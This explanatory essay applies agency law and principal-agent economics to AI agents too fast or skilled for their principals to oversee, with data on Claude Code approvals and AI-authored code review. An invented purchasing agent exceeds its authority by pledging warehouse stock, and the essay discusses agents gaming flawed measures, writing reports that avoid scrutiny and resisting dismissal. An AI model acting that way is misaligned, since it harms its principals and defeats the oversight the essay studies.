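# Agency Law and AI Agents Whose Principals Cannot Follow Them

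## What does agency law expect a principal to be able to do?

Agency is the legal relationship in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. A shop assistant who sells the owner's goods is an agent, as is a broker who trades for a client or an executive who signs contracts for a company. When an agent acts within the powers the principal has given, the legal consequences fall on the principal. When a shop assistant sells goods, for example, the shop owner is the seller and has to hand them over. Agency law covers when an agent's act counts as the principal's own, what the two owe each other, and how far an outsider who deals with the agent can hold the principal to the result.

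Judges developed the rules of agency for human agents, whose principals could more or less keep up with them. An AI agent, software that pursues goals and takes actions for someone, can act faster than that person can read. It may also do the work better than any human checking it. Whether agency is still a sound model for making an AI answer to someone depends a good deal on what judges assumed about the principal.

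### Agents, authority and loyalty

US lawyers usually begin with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of the case law, whose main sections appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal shows an agent that they want the agent to act for them and under their control, and the agent agrees. The agent must represent the principal in dealings with third parties, and the principal must control the agent or at least have the right to. Federal judges in the western United States explain the control requirement to juries with the Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, under which a right to control the "manner and means" of the work is enough.

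The relationship is also fiduciary, so the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and not for the agent's own. *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, by Deborah DeMott, a Duke University law professor who was the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), treats loyalty and control as jointly essential. The parties generally need no written contract, and if their agreement in substance creates an agency, the duties apply despite any disclaimer.

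In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the sponsors of a California ballot initiative against same-sex marriage asked the US Supreme Court to let them defend it on appeal as the state's agents, after the state's elected officials had declined to defend it. The majority held that they were not agents, because they "answer to no one" and nobody reviewed their choice of arguments. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) explains that an agent acts as an extension of the principal and has to follow the principal's present wishes, while some other fiduciaries, such as trustees, use their own judgement in the beneficiary's place. The sponsors may have served the voters sincerely, but they were not the voters' agents because the voters had no way to direct them.

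An agent's power extends as far as its actual authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example. At three in the afternoon, an employer hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, says it is urgent, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although rival services cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, given the hurry and the employer's silence about price. In a variant from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the employer sets a limit of $100. Spending $150 then exceeds the assistant's authority, and the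 assistant may owe the employer the difference.

Riedl and Desai liken actual authority to a software specification, which states what a program should do. In both cases, nobody can list every acceptable action in advance. A human agent fills the gaps by interpreting the principal's wishes reasonably and acting loyally. If a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not keep the spare $1,000, even though the principal never thought to forbid it.

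### The economists' version

People who write about AI often switch between the legal concept of agency and the much broader economic concept behind the "principal-agent problem." Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 definition, which DeMott quotes, counts as agency any arrangement in which people engage someone to perform a service and delegate some of the decisions. Under that definition, a company's directors are agents of its shareholders, but in law they are not. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement's introduction expressly denies that directors stand in a relationship of "true agency" to shareholders.

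Economists focus on the fact that the agent usually knows more than the principal and may want something different. A job candidate knows their own competence better than the employer does, and after the hire the employer may struggle to tell whether the employee did the work well. "Agency costs" are the losses from the gap between the principal's goals and the agent's behaviour, plus the cost of arranging and monitoring the work. Economists look for incentives and checks that would reduce these costs, while lawyers ask what the agent owed and whether the principal must bear the legal consequences of what the agent did.

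Economics and law both describe a vulnerable principal. But an economist's principal may have no right to give the agent orders, whereas a principal in law must have that right and keep it throughout the relationship. The legal version is therefore more useful for asking about oversight, because it includes a fairly detailed account of what the principal is meant to do once the agent has started work.

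### Why apply this to AI?

AI researchers turn to agency law because of an old worry. Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. Today's researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it accepts and supports correction, changed instructions and shutdown by its principal. A corrigible AI has to answer to someone, and agency law is the most developed account of what that involves. Under section 8.09, an agent must comply with all the principal's lawful instructions. Section 3.10 lets the principal revoke the agent's authority at any time, whatever the two had agreed, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. *AI and Accountability*, from New York University's Information Law Institute, describes work on verifying that AI systems comply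 with an agent's duties. It presents this work as usable with present systems and as a way of managing alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, over the long term.

Corrigibility does not match agency exactly, because it is a property of the AI, while agency is a relationship between a principal and an agent. An AI could accept every correction it was offered and still go uncorrected because its principal never saw what was wrong.

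There is also a legal obstacle, because the Restatement's definition of agency applies to persons. Section 1.04(5) limits "person" to individuals and to organisations, governments and other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, which software lacks. In a comment on section 1.04, which Kolt quotes, the drafters described computer programs as tools, or "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that they wrote "at present", which leaves room for change, and that they cited a single article in support and left out earlier scholarship on the other side.

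Scholars still disagree about whether agency law should extend to AI systems. Kolt finds a possible compromise in the work of Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in which the case for applying agency doctrine grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman argues nearly the opposite, that agency stops being useful just where an AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. He reasons that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority, and that the agency model then presumes the AI itself can bear responsibility. Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to a relationship and does not fear a lawsuit, so it lacks two of the main things that agency relationships between humans rely on.

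Agency law therefore serves as an analogy for AI. Kolt calls it an "analytic lens". Desai and Riedl treat it as a description of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineers for ways to do so. Chesterman's objection is serious if the aim is to decide who pays for the damage. It is weaker against using agency law as a model of oversight, because a human's ability to direct and correct an AI does not depend on whether anyone could sue the AI.

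### An invented example

In an invented case, a wholesaler's owner tells an AI purchasing agent to cut supply costs by 10 per cent without endangering deliveries. Overnight the agent renegotiates 3,000 contracts. In 40 of them it exceeds its authority by pledging the goods in the firm's warehouse as security. Nothing the owner said or did gave the agent reason to believe she wanted this, and a supplier who enforced such a pledge could take goods the firm needs for its deliveries.

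The owner can read 30 contracts a day, so a full review takes her 100 working days, or about five months. The 40 contracts with pledges make up 1.3 per cent of the total. If she reads in random order, she has roughly a two-in-three chance of reading none of them on the first day, and on average she reaches the last one on the 98th day. This assumes that she recognises a pledge when she sees it and that the agent does nothing new in the meantime.

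Under the Restatement's view of software, the AI is the owner's tool, and a court might well treat the pledges as her own acts. If we instead treat the AI, by analogy, as her agent, what would she have to be able to do for the rules of agency law to protect her?

### Following the agent

First, the principal would have to keep up with the agent's work. Her control in agency law continues after the first instruction. She can send what DeMott calls interim instructions while the work is under way, and she can end the agent's authority even when doing so breaches a contract. Both powers are useful only if she knows roughly what the agent is doing and how far it has got.

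The Restatement accepts that a principal's control will always be incomplete in practice, because no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands" (section 1.01, comment f, quoted by Kolt). But the same comment sets a minimum, in a passage that Desai and Riedl reproduce. The right of control "presupposes" that throughout the relationship the principal keeps the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and revoke the agent's authority.

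That passage is the closest the Restatement comes to stating what a principal must be able to do. The word "capacity" in it could mean practical ability, but it more probably means a legal power that the principal has not given away, because the comment explains a right and the Restatement uses "capacity" in a legal sense elsewhere. On this second reading, the wholesaler's owner clearly had the capacity, since she was legally free to interrupt the agent after any of the 3,000 contracts. But she was asleep, and the agent had made all 40 pledges before she could have objected to the first. If she revokes its authority in the morning, she prevents further contracts but leaves the existing ones as they are.

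### Judging the agent's reports

A principal who was not present when the agent acted has to rely on what the agent tells her, and agency law entitles her to that information. Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts it knows or should know if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. Under section 8.12, the agent must keep accounts and present them to the principal. Kolt adds that agents must disclose their own breaches of duty and bear the burden of showing that the disclosure was sufficient.

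These duties exist because the principal starts out ignorant, but they assume that she can use an account once she has it. Suppose the purchasing agent reports that costs are down by 10 per cent and that no delivery has been late. The report may be true and still omit the pledges. A human purchasing manager who gave such a report would be in breach of duty, but the owner can enforce the duty only if she finds out about the pledges, or knows enough to ask what the suppliers received in return. If the agent instead handed over all 3,000 contracts, she would be about as unlikely to notice the 40 pledges as if she had read a one-line summary. Kolt raises a further difficulty with AI agents, which is that nobody yet has a settled way to establish what the system "knows" or "should know".

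### Consenting

Under section 8.06, an agent may do something that would otherwise be disloyal if the principal consents. The agent must have acted in good faith, disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly, and the consent must cover a specific act or a foreseeable type of act. Under section 4.06, approval after the fact, which lawyers call ratification, does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and did not realise that she lacked them.

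A material fact is one that would reasonably affect the principal's decision. The scheme thus relies on a principal who can weigh the facts once she has them. The wholesaler's owner can probably weigh a single pledge, because she knows her stock, her customers and her overdraft. It is much less clear whether she can weigh 40 pledges in combination with 3,000 new sets of terms.

### No test of competence

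The rules assume that a principal can follow the agent's work, judge it and consent to it, but they do not require a principal to be able to do so or to be competent in the agent's trade. To act through an agent, an individual needs only the legal capacity to do the act in person (section 3.04). An adult who knows no law can therefore hire a lawyer. Section 3.08 ends an agent's authority when the principal loses capacity, for instance after a court has found the principal incapable, but it does not apply when the principal merely can no longer follow the agent's work.

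People often hire agents because they lack the skill themselves, so the law requires more of the agent. According to Desai and Riedl, an agent with special skills or knowledge must meet a standard of care that matches that expertise, and also owes the principal duties of loyalty and disclosure.

In *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994), which DeMott discusses, investors sued a commodities broker over its commissions and fees. The fee structure was complicated, and clients could not find out about it from anyone else. The Illinois court held that the broker had a fiduciary duty to explain its charges even to prospective clients, before any agency had begun. Requiring an explanation works if the client can follow it in the time available, which is a reasonable assumption for a schedule of fees.

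## How does a superhuman agent differ from a human expert?

Many clients could not follow an expert's work no matter how much time they had. A patient cannot judge how a surgeon ties off an artery, and few people who commission a bridge could check the engineer's calculations. They are mostly better off for hiring these experts anyway, so it is not obvious why an even more skilled agent should be a problem.

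In a 1968 passage that Kolt quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow similarly argued that people choose an agent for specialised knowledge, so "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff, whom Kolt also quotes, adds that clients often hire an agent because they lack the necessary skill, and that this lack also leaves them open to abuse.

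So agency has never required clients to understand an expert's work in detail. But clients do not rely on trust alone. The law and the professions protect them in several ways, all of which require someone who can judge the work.

### What protects the client instead

The most important protection is liability after the fact. Kolt cites Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel's comparison to criminal law, which deters bank robbers with penalties rather than by searches of everyone who enters a bank. Similarly, a client does not have to watch a lawyer who expects to pay damages for disloyalty or carelessness. But someone has to establish later that the lawyer was careless. The judge and jury in a malpractice case usually cannot tell by themselves, so other lawyers testify about what a competent colleague would have done.

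Under section 8.08 of the Restatement, the standard of care rises with the agent's expertise and is based on what others with the same skills normally do. A court would struggle to apply this standard to the only tax adviser in the world, because there would be no other advisers to compare them with.

Under licensing, examiners who know the trade test newcomers before clients hire them, and a professional body can expel members who fall short. A client can also get a second opinion and then only has to compare two conclusions, but the second expert has to be good enough to notice the first one's mistake.

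Even payment by results, which seems to demand the least understanding from the principal, can leave the principal unable to judge how well the agent did. An estate agent earns a commission when the house sells. The owner can see that it has sold, but not whether it would have fetched more with another month on the market. For some work, nobody can judge the quality of a decision when the expert makes it. Kolt gives the example of investment advice, where there may be no information or standard at the time for telling a sound choice from a poor one.

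In each case the client relies on someone else's understanding, whether that of a peer, an examiner, an expert witness or a court that has heard expert testimony.

### An experiment with ignorant buyers

Economists call something a credence good if the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the seller provided it. Car repairs are a common example. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter set up such markets in a laboratory with 936 participants.

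Each buyer had a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and only the seller found out which. The seller could provide a cheap treatment, which cost 2 units and cured only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which cost 6 and cured both. A cure was worth 10 to the buyer. Buyers learned whether the treatment had worked and what they had to pay. A seller could therefore cheat in three ways: treating too little, treating too much, or providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one.

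The experimenters then added safeguards, alone and in combination. Under liability, sellers had to provide a treatment that would cure the buyer. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers could not charge for one they had not provided. In some markets buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and in some the sellers competed for customers.

In the laboratory, liability made a large difference but verifiability had little effect, although theory predicted that either would be enough to make the market efficient. Letting sellers build a reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

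The result for liability is encouraging, but it depends on how the experimenters implemented liability. Their software had access to each buyer's true problem and prevented liable sellers from undertreating, but courts have no infallible, free way to determine what a buyer needed. Verifiability's poor results are relevant to AI too. A buyer who sees which treatment the seller provided is in much the same position as a principal with a complete log of an agent's actions, because neither can tell from this what the job required.

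### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt groups the standard remedies for agency problems by when they apply: incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards. He argues that all three weaken when the agent is an AI.

Commissions and fines work on people because people want money, but an AI agent may not. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Designers might be able to make an agent care about its own wealth, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt also thinks that incentives often target the wrong problem, because AI agents tend to fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. For instance, a customer service agent might misstate a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation.

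This last point is less relevant to a superhuman agent, which is competent by definition. The concern is then whether the agent is pursuing the right goal. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that if people leave something they care about out of an AI's objective, the AI will often find a solution that pushes the omitted thing to an extreme. The wholesaler's purchasing agent did this on a small scale when it pledged the owner's stock to cut her costs.

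Monitoring gets harder because AI agents work fast and in large numbers, and because people may hand them tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. Kolt quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who describe a "basic tautological challenge" in relying on humans to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. Other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though Kolt warns that they could have the same faults.

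Enforcement normally means dismissing the agent, penalising it or damaging its reputation. Dismissal may be too expensive if a business has come to depend on the agent, and a capable enough agent might resist it. Penalties and reputational damage do little to deter software that does not value money, freedom or its reputation. Designing an agent to value its freedom so that it fears punishment would also give it a reason to avoid being shut down.

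Kolt's arguments about incentives and enforcement apply to the software and much less to the companies behind it. Developers and firms that run AI agents care about money, and Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to their reputations. Lawmakers could deter these companies by making them liable for what their agents do, as they already make employers liable for what employees do at work. But a court would still have to find that the agent had done something wrong, which requires someone who can judge its work. Monitoring is therefore the most serious of Kolt's three limits, because the partial solution to the other two depends on it.

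People might fail to monitor an AI agent for at least three reasons. It might work too fast for them, be better at the job than they are, or do things they have no concepts for. These problems call for different remedies, but writers on AI often treat them as one.

### Speed and volume

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of her company. When she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours, or nearly 17 days, pass for her staff. They wait two days for her to finish a one-hour meeting, and a year for them is about a week for her.

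Clark writes in *Import AI 435*, his newsletter on AI research, that the employees would then develop well-meaning ways of working around the executive, because the company cannot run in real time if it has to wait for someone who is slow and only intermittently available. This can happen without any disloyalty. The executive keeps formal authority (the right to decide), but real authority (effective control over what the company decides) passes to the staff.

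Aguirre uses the analogy to argue that differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control of a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in general) "either impossible or meaningless", even if it were perfectly aligned with human goals. This seems too strong as a claim about speed, because the slow executive in his analogy could presumably understand any given decision if the company waited for her.

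If speed is the only problem, more people and more time will help. The wholesaler's owner needed 100 working days to read 3,000 contracts, but ten equally good readers could do it in ten. She could also read a random sample. With 40 pledges among the 3,000, a sample of about 215 contracts, which she could read in just over seven days, would give her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. After finding one, she would know what to look for in the rest.

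Courts are even less affected, because they work after the event. A judge can spend two years examining what an agent did in one night, and expert witnesses can take as long as they like over each contract. Liability, professional standards and licensing can therefore still work when the agent is much faster than people. The difference in speed defeats the protections a principal has to use before or during the work, such as interim instructions, revocation and a second opinion on what the agent is about to do. Losing these protections is serious if the harm is irreversible. The loss also gets worse if the agent never stops, since ten people who read 300 contracts a day will fall further behind an agent that signs 3,000 every night.

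People might accept this for small decisions and keep the large ones for themselves. In a discussion of military AI in the newsletter Understanding AI, one contributor points out that Waymo's self-driving cars already make second-by-second decisions on their own, and expects human commanders to keep choosing where to fight and what kinds of target to attack. That division is reasonable as long as small decisions do not add up to large ones. In the slow executive's company they probably would, because by the time she had chosen a strategy, her staff would have closed off most of the alternatives by signing leases, hiring people and making promises to customers.

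### Skill

The defining difficulty with a superhuman agent is that it does the delegated work better than any human who might check it. A surgeon's patient can consult another surgeon, but the principal of a superhuman agent cannot find a human with comparable skill. Adding human reviewers is much less useful if none of them can tell a good decision from a bad one.

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. If it had given equally unusual legal advice, an expert witness might have truthfully testified that no competent lawyer would have given it, but that testimony would not have been evidence of a fault.

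The standard of care is hard to apply for the same reason. Section 8.08 compares an agent with others who have the same skills. If humans are no longer a suitable comparison, the obvious alternative is other AI agents, but many of those may be copies of the same model. Copies would tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing the agent with them might not reveal its errors. Licensing would work a little better, because examiners can set problems with known answers even if they could not have solved them. But they would learn little about how the agent handles problems whose answers nobody knows.

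In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that political theory rests on a similar assumption, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, which Rost calls "cognitive comparability". Rost imagines giving a superintelligent AI limited powers of government and asks whether the arrangement could satisfy six conditions, drawn partly from what people expect of central banks and constitutional courts. The conditions are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination (nobody holds an unchecked power to interfere with others), subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) and institutional resilience.

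Rost finds structural failures on four of the six conditions. Better institutional design might repair two of these, subsidiarity and resilience. Rost thinks new theory is needed for the other two, which are giving citizens reasons they can follow and protecting them from domination by a permanently more capable authority. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no data, and it concerns AI that governs people, which is very different from an AI that buys stock for a wholesaler. Its conditions are also demanding, and Rost acknowledges that existing institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly.

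However, one of Rost's findings does apply to a client's protections. In existing institutions the various checks are fairly independent, so one can catch what another misses. When the difference in ability is radical, they start to fail together, because each relies on the same capacity for oversight. An incompetent surgeon who gets past the licensing board may still lose a lawsuit, or a second doctor may warn the patient. But if nobody could judge surgery, the board, the second opinion and the expert witness would all fail at once, and counting the client's protections on paper would overstate how safe the client is.

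Rost adds that the agent might even understand the principal far better than the principal understands the agent. A purchasing agent that could predict which clauses its owner was likely to question could write reports that never prompted her to ask about them.

A principal who cannot assess the work might still assess the agent's record. Most people choose a surgeon this way, and it resembles the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Rost discusses. On that account, people may have good reason to follow an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, provided that following it helps them do what they already have reason to do. They only need to know how well it has done in the past. Results can be clear even when the reasoning is not, as when Lee Sedol knew he had lost to AlphaGo without needing to understand its move. A gap in skill therefore damages protections based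 on results less than it damages the others.

The rules of Go define a win completely, but success in business, law or medicine is rarely so well defined. Kolt argues that highly capable AI agents are likely to reach measurable goals by sacrificing those that are hard to measure. An agent running an online shop might make an easily measured profit by ethically dubious methods that are much harder to detect. He also cites work by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that more capable agents often score higher on a flawed measure and lower on what the designers wanted. An agent's greater capability therefore strengthens the case for paying by results only if the principal can measure most of what she cares about.

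### Concepts

A principal who judges only by results must still be able to tell good results from bad. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers an AI with options that people could not have imagined and that human concepts fit badly. A human author cannot give direct examples of such options, so Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes a series of short memoirs by those humans.

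In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the ant colonies and kill anteaters with spears, which are tasks that ants can grasp. When a disease strikes, the humans do nothing useful, because nobody aligned them to study disease. In the second, the humans have more freedom and a drive that killing anteaters satisfies. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to ant colonies so that they can satisfy this drive by killing them. The ants would be better off without humans. But they have no concept of a farm, so they could not have forbidden the farms in advance and cannot understand them afterwards.

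Later memoirs describe attempts to fix this. In one, the humans may study the world freely but may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they cannot develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans may do almost anything as long as they leave the anthill alone. They end up filling other planets with laboratories to defend the ants, who do not know what a planet is. In the last, a human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because ants who could understand such things would no longer be ants.

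In legal terms, the council is now closer to a trustee than an agent, because the ants have no wishes about spacecraft or relativity for it to follow.

If an agent relies on concepts its client lacks, all the usual protections would fail, including payment by results. To sue, the client must be able to say what harm the agent did, and to pay by results, they must be able to name the result. Neither a second opinion nor an honest and complete report helps if the client cannot connect its terms to anything they want.

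Conitzer does not claim that AI will be to people as people are to ants, and he lists several milder possibilities. AI might be only somewhat more intelligent than people, who could then still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He doubts this, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if they were already near a limit on intelligence. He finds it more realistic that AI will at first surpass people in certain respects, such as speed, scale or engineering, and says this could be dangerous enough.

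The comparison with ants probably exaggerates the gap in one way. Ants can never acquire the concept of a farm, but people regularly learn concepts their grandparents lacked, and they learn them through language, which an AI could use to teach them. Conitzer takes this reply seriously but sees no reason to be confident that humans can grasp everything important. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit, because physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of it a century after its development. But physicists make very accurate predictions with quantum theory, and engineers use it to build lasers, so people can use a theory well without finding it intuitive. For most tasks that a wholesaler, a patient or a litigant would delegate, the gap in skill is a more immediate concern than the gap in concepts.

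### How much does a controller need?

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines, organisms and organisations, offers a more general argument that a simple controller cannot manage a complicated system. The argument comes from Ross Ashby, who in 1956 called it the law of requisite variety. A controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it may meet. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of four requirements for being in control. A heating system that cannot cope with a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year.

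A simple version of the law follows from counting. Suppose there are 12 possible disturbances and a controller has three responses, and that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then each outcome can come from at most three disturbances, one for each response, so the 12 disturbances must produce at least four outcomes. The controller would need 12 responses to produce the same outcome every time.

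A single response can cover many disturbances, so a principal may still be able to control a superhuman agent without having a separate response to each thing the agent might do. For example, switching a machine off before it acts has the same outcome whatever the machine was about to do. Chin and colleagues also accept that someone can control a whole without controlling each part. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep, and a delivery company can leave its drivers to decide how to drive.

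The principal therefore needs to distinguish the cases that matter to her and have a response to each, but she does not need to match every move the agent makes. The wholesaler's owner could stay in control of 3,000 contracts if she could reliably tell which ones contain pledges. Restricting the agent, for example to standard contracts, would make this easier. But Chin and colleagues point out that enforcing alignment in this way typically reduces what a system can do in response to events, much as Conitzer's humans could not save the ants using only actions that ants recognise.

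Chin and colleagues interpret a related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby to mean that whoever makes the decisions must have a good model of what they are trying to control. This requirement is harder to avoid, because a principal can use the same off switch against many dangers but still has to know when to press it.

### Do smarter agents make the problem worse?

Some economists doubt that greater intelligence makes the agency problem much worse. In 2019 the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson replied to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Hanson argued that economic theory predicts only modest trouble. Economists measure this trouble partly by agency rent, which is what an agent can extract because the principal cannot fully observe its work. Hanson saw no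 general result showing that rents rise as agents become smarter. He gave the example of a rich child, perhaps a young monarch, who needs someone to manage a fortune, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable manager.

A standard textbook model supports him up to a point. Suppose an agent can work, at a cost to itself of *c*, or shirk at no cost. The principal cannot see which it does, but she can see whether it succeeds, which happens with probability *p* if it works and *q* if it shirks. She pays a bonus *w* for success and nothing for failure. The agent will work only if *pw* − *c* is at least *qw*, so the smallest bonus that motivates it is *c*/(*p* − *q*). At that bonus, the agent's rent, which is its expected pay minus the cost of its effort, is *qc*/(*p* − *q*).

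If *c* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.4, the bonus is 25 and the rent is 10. If the agent becomes more skilled, so that its honest work succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the rent falls to 8, which illustrates Hanson's point.

But in this model "success" means whatever the principal takes for success. If the agent gets better at making poor work look good, so that *q* rises to 0.7 while *p* stays at 0.8, the rent rises to 70. If *q* reaches *p*, the principal cannot tell work from shirking, and no bonus is large enough. Greater intelligence could change either number, and the theory does not determine which will change more. The problem matters even if an AI does not want a bonus, because developers who reward it for results that look good have the same difficulty telling good work from bad.

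The example of the rich child also assumes that the child has a lot of outside help. A dishonest manager would have to deal with auditors, courts, rival managers and other adults, some of whom know as much about finance as the manager does. Without this help, a more capable manager is much less clearly the better choice.

*What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us about AI Risk?*, a 2020 review by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, found few economic models in which the agent is far more intelligent than the principal. The models usually assume that the principal knows what actions the agent could take, which excludes an agent that thinks of something the principal never imagined. They also tend to assume that someone will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing models neither rule out Christiano's worries nor do much to confirm them. Hanson's argument therefore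 gives good reason to doubt that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous, but it is less reassuring about superhuman agents, because the models mostly leave out cases where the agent has skills and concepts that the principal lacks.

Optimists can also point out that judging a plan is often easier than devising one. An article on Understanding AI observes that people often give better and more detailed feedback once they see a concrete proposal. For example, a chief executive who sees the blueprint for a new factory may realise she forgot to ask for something. One reader objected that this assumes a limit on how capable AI will become.

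The article is right about many ordinary cases. The wholesaler's owner did not think to forbid pledges, but she would probably have objected as soon as someone showed her one. The executive can see from a blueprint that her factory has no loading bay, but she would normally rely on a second engineer to tell her that a beam was too weak, because she could not see that herself.

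## How well can people keep track of what AI agents do?

Most of the evidence on how people oversee AI agents comes from programming, because programmers started using agents early. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through its public interface, and almost half were software engineering (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). Programming is probably one of the easier jobs to oversee. A programmer can test code before relying on it, whereas checking a legal opinion may take as much expertise as writing one.

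Workplace records show how people supervise agents, but rarely show what they missed. In controlled studies, researchers plant the mistake themselves, so they know who missed it, but participants have less at stake than they would at work. Incident reports show how long a particular failure went unnoticed, but are little help in estimating how often that happens.

### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A user describes a task, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands until it finishes or has a question, or until the user interrupts it. In early 2026 it asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

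Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. In agency law terms, they rely less on giving permission in advance and more on interim instructions.

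That reading is plausible, but we cannot tell from the interruption rate whether users stepped in at the right moments. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17 per cent of cases, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

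A user who watches an agent for trouble also has to be present when it happens. This is easy for most turns, since half last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have become longer. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a program for that long.

Human involvement was also lower on harder work. On the public interface, people were involved in 87 per cent of the actions for very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent of those for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions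 in the sample.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, so much of the oversight in these sessions depended on Claude's judgement of when the user would want to know something.

### Ninety-seven per cent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This high rate suggests that many people click through by reflex. The article also announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to present human approval in a poor light.

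A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison within the same product, where users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The same people can evidently be quite critical when they have one decision to make about something they understand, but are much less critical when they make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, each about a single command.

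Many users have let Claude Code run commands without approving them first. About 62 per cent had at some point bypassed the permission system or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before anyone merges it into the main version. This review is one of the best-documented forms of human oversight because the software records who reviewed each change.

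*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

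Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. If the human-reviewed share was also 89 per cent in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

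The remaining reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and to have handled the extra work by approving it with little scrutiny.

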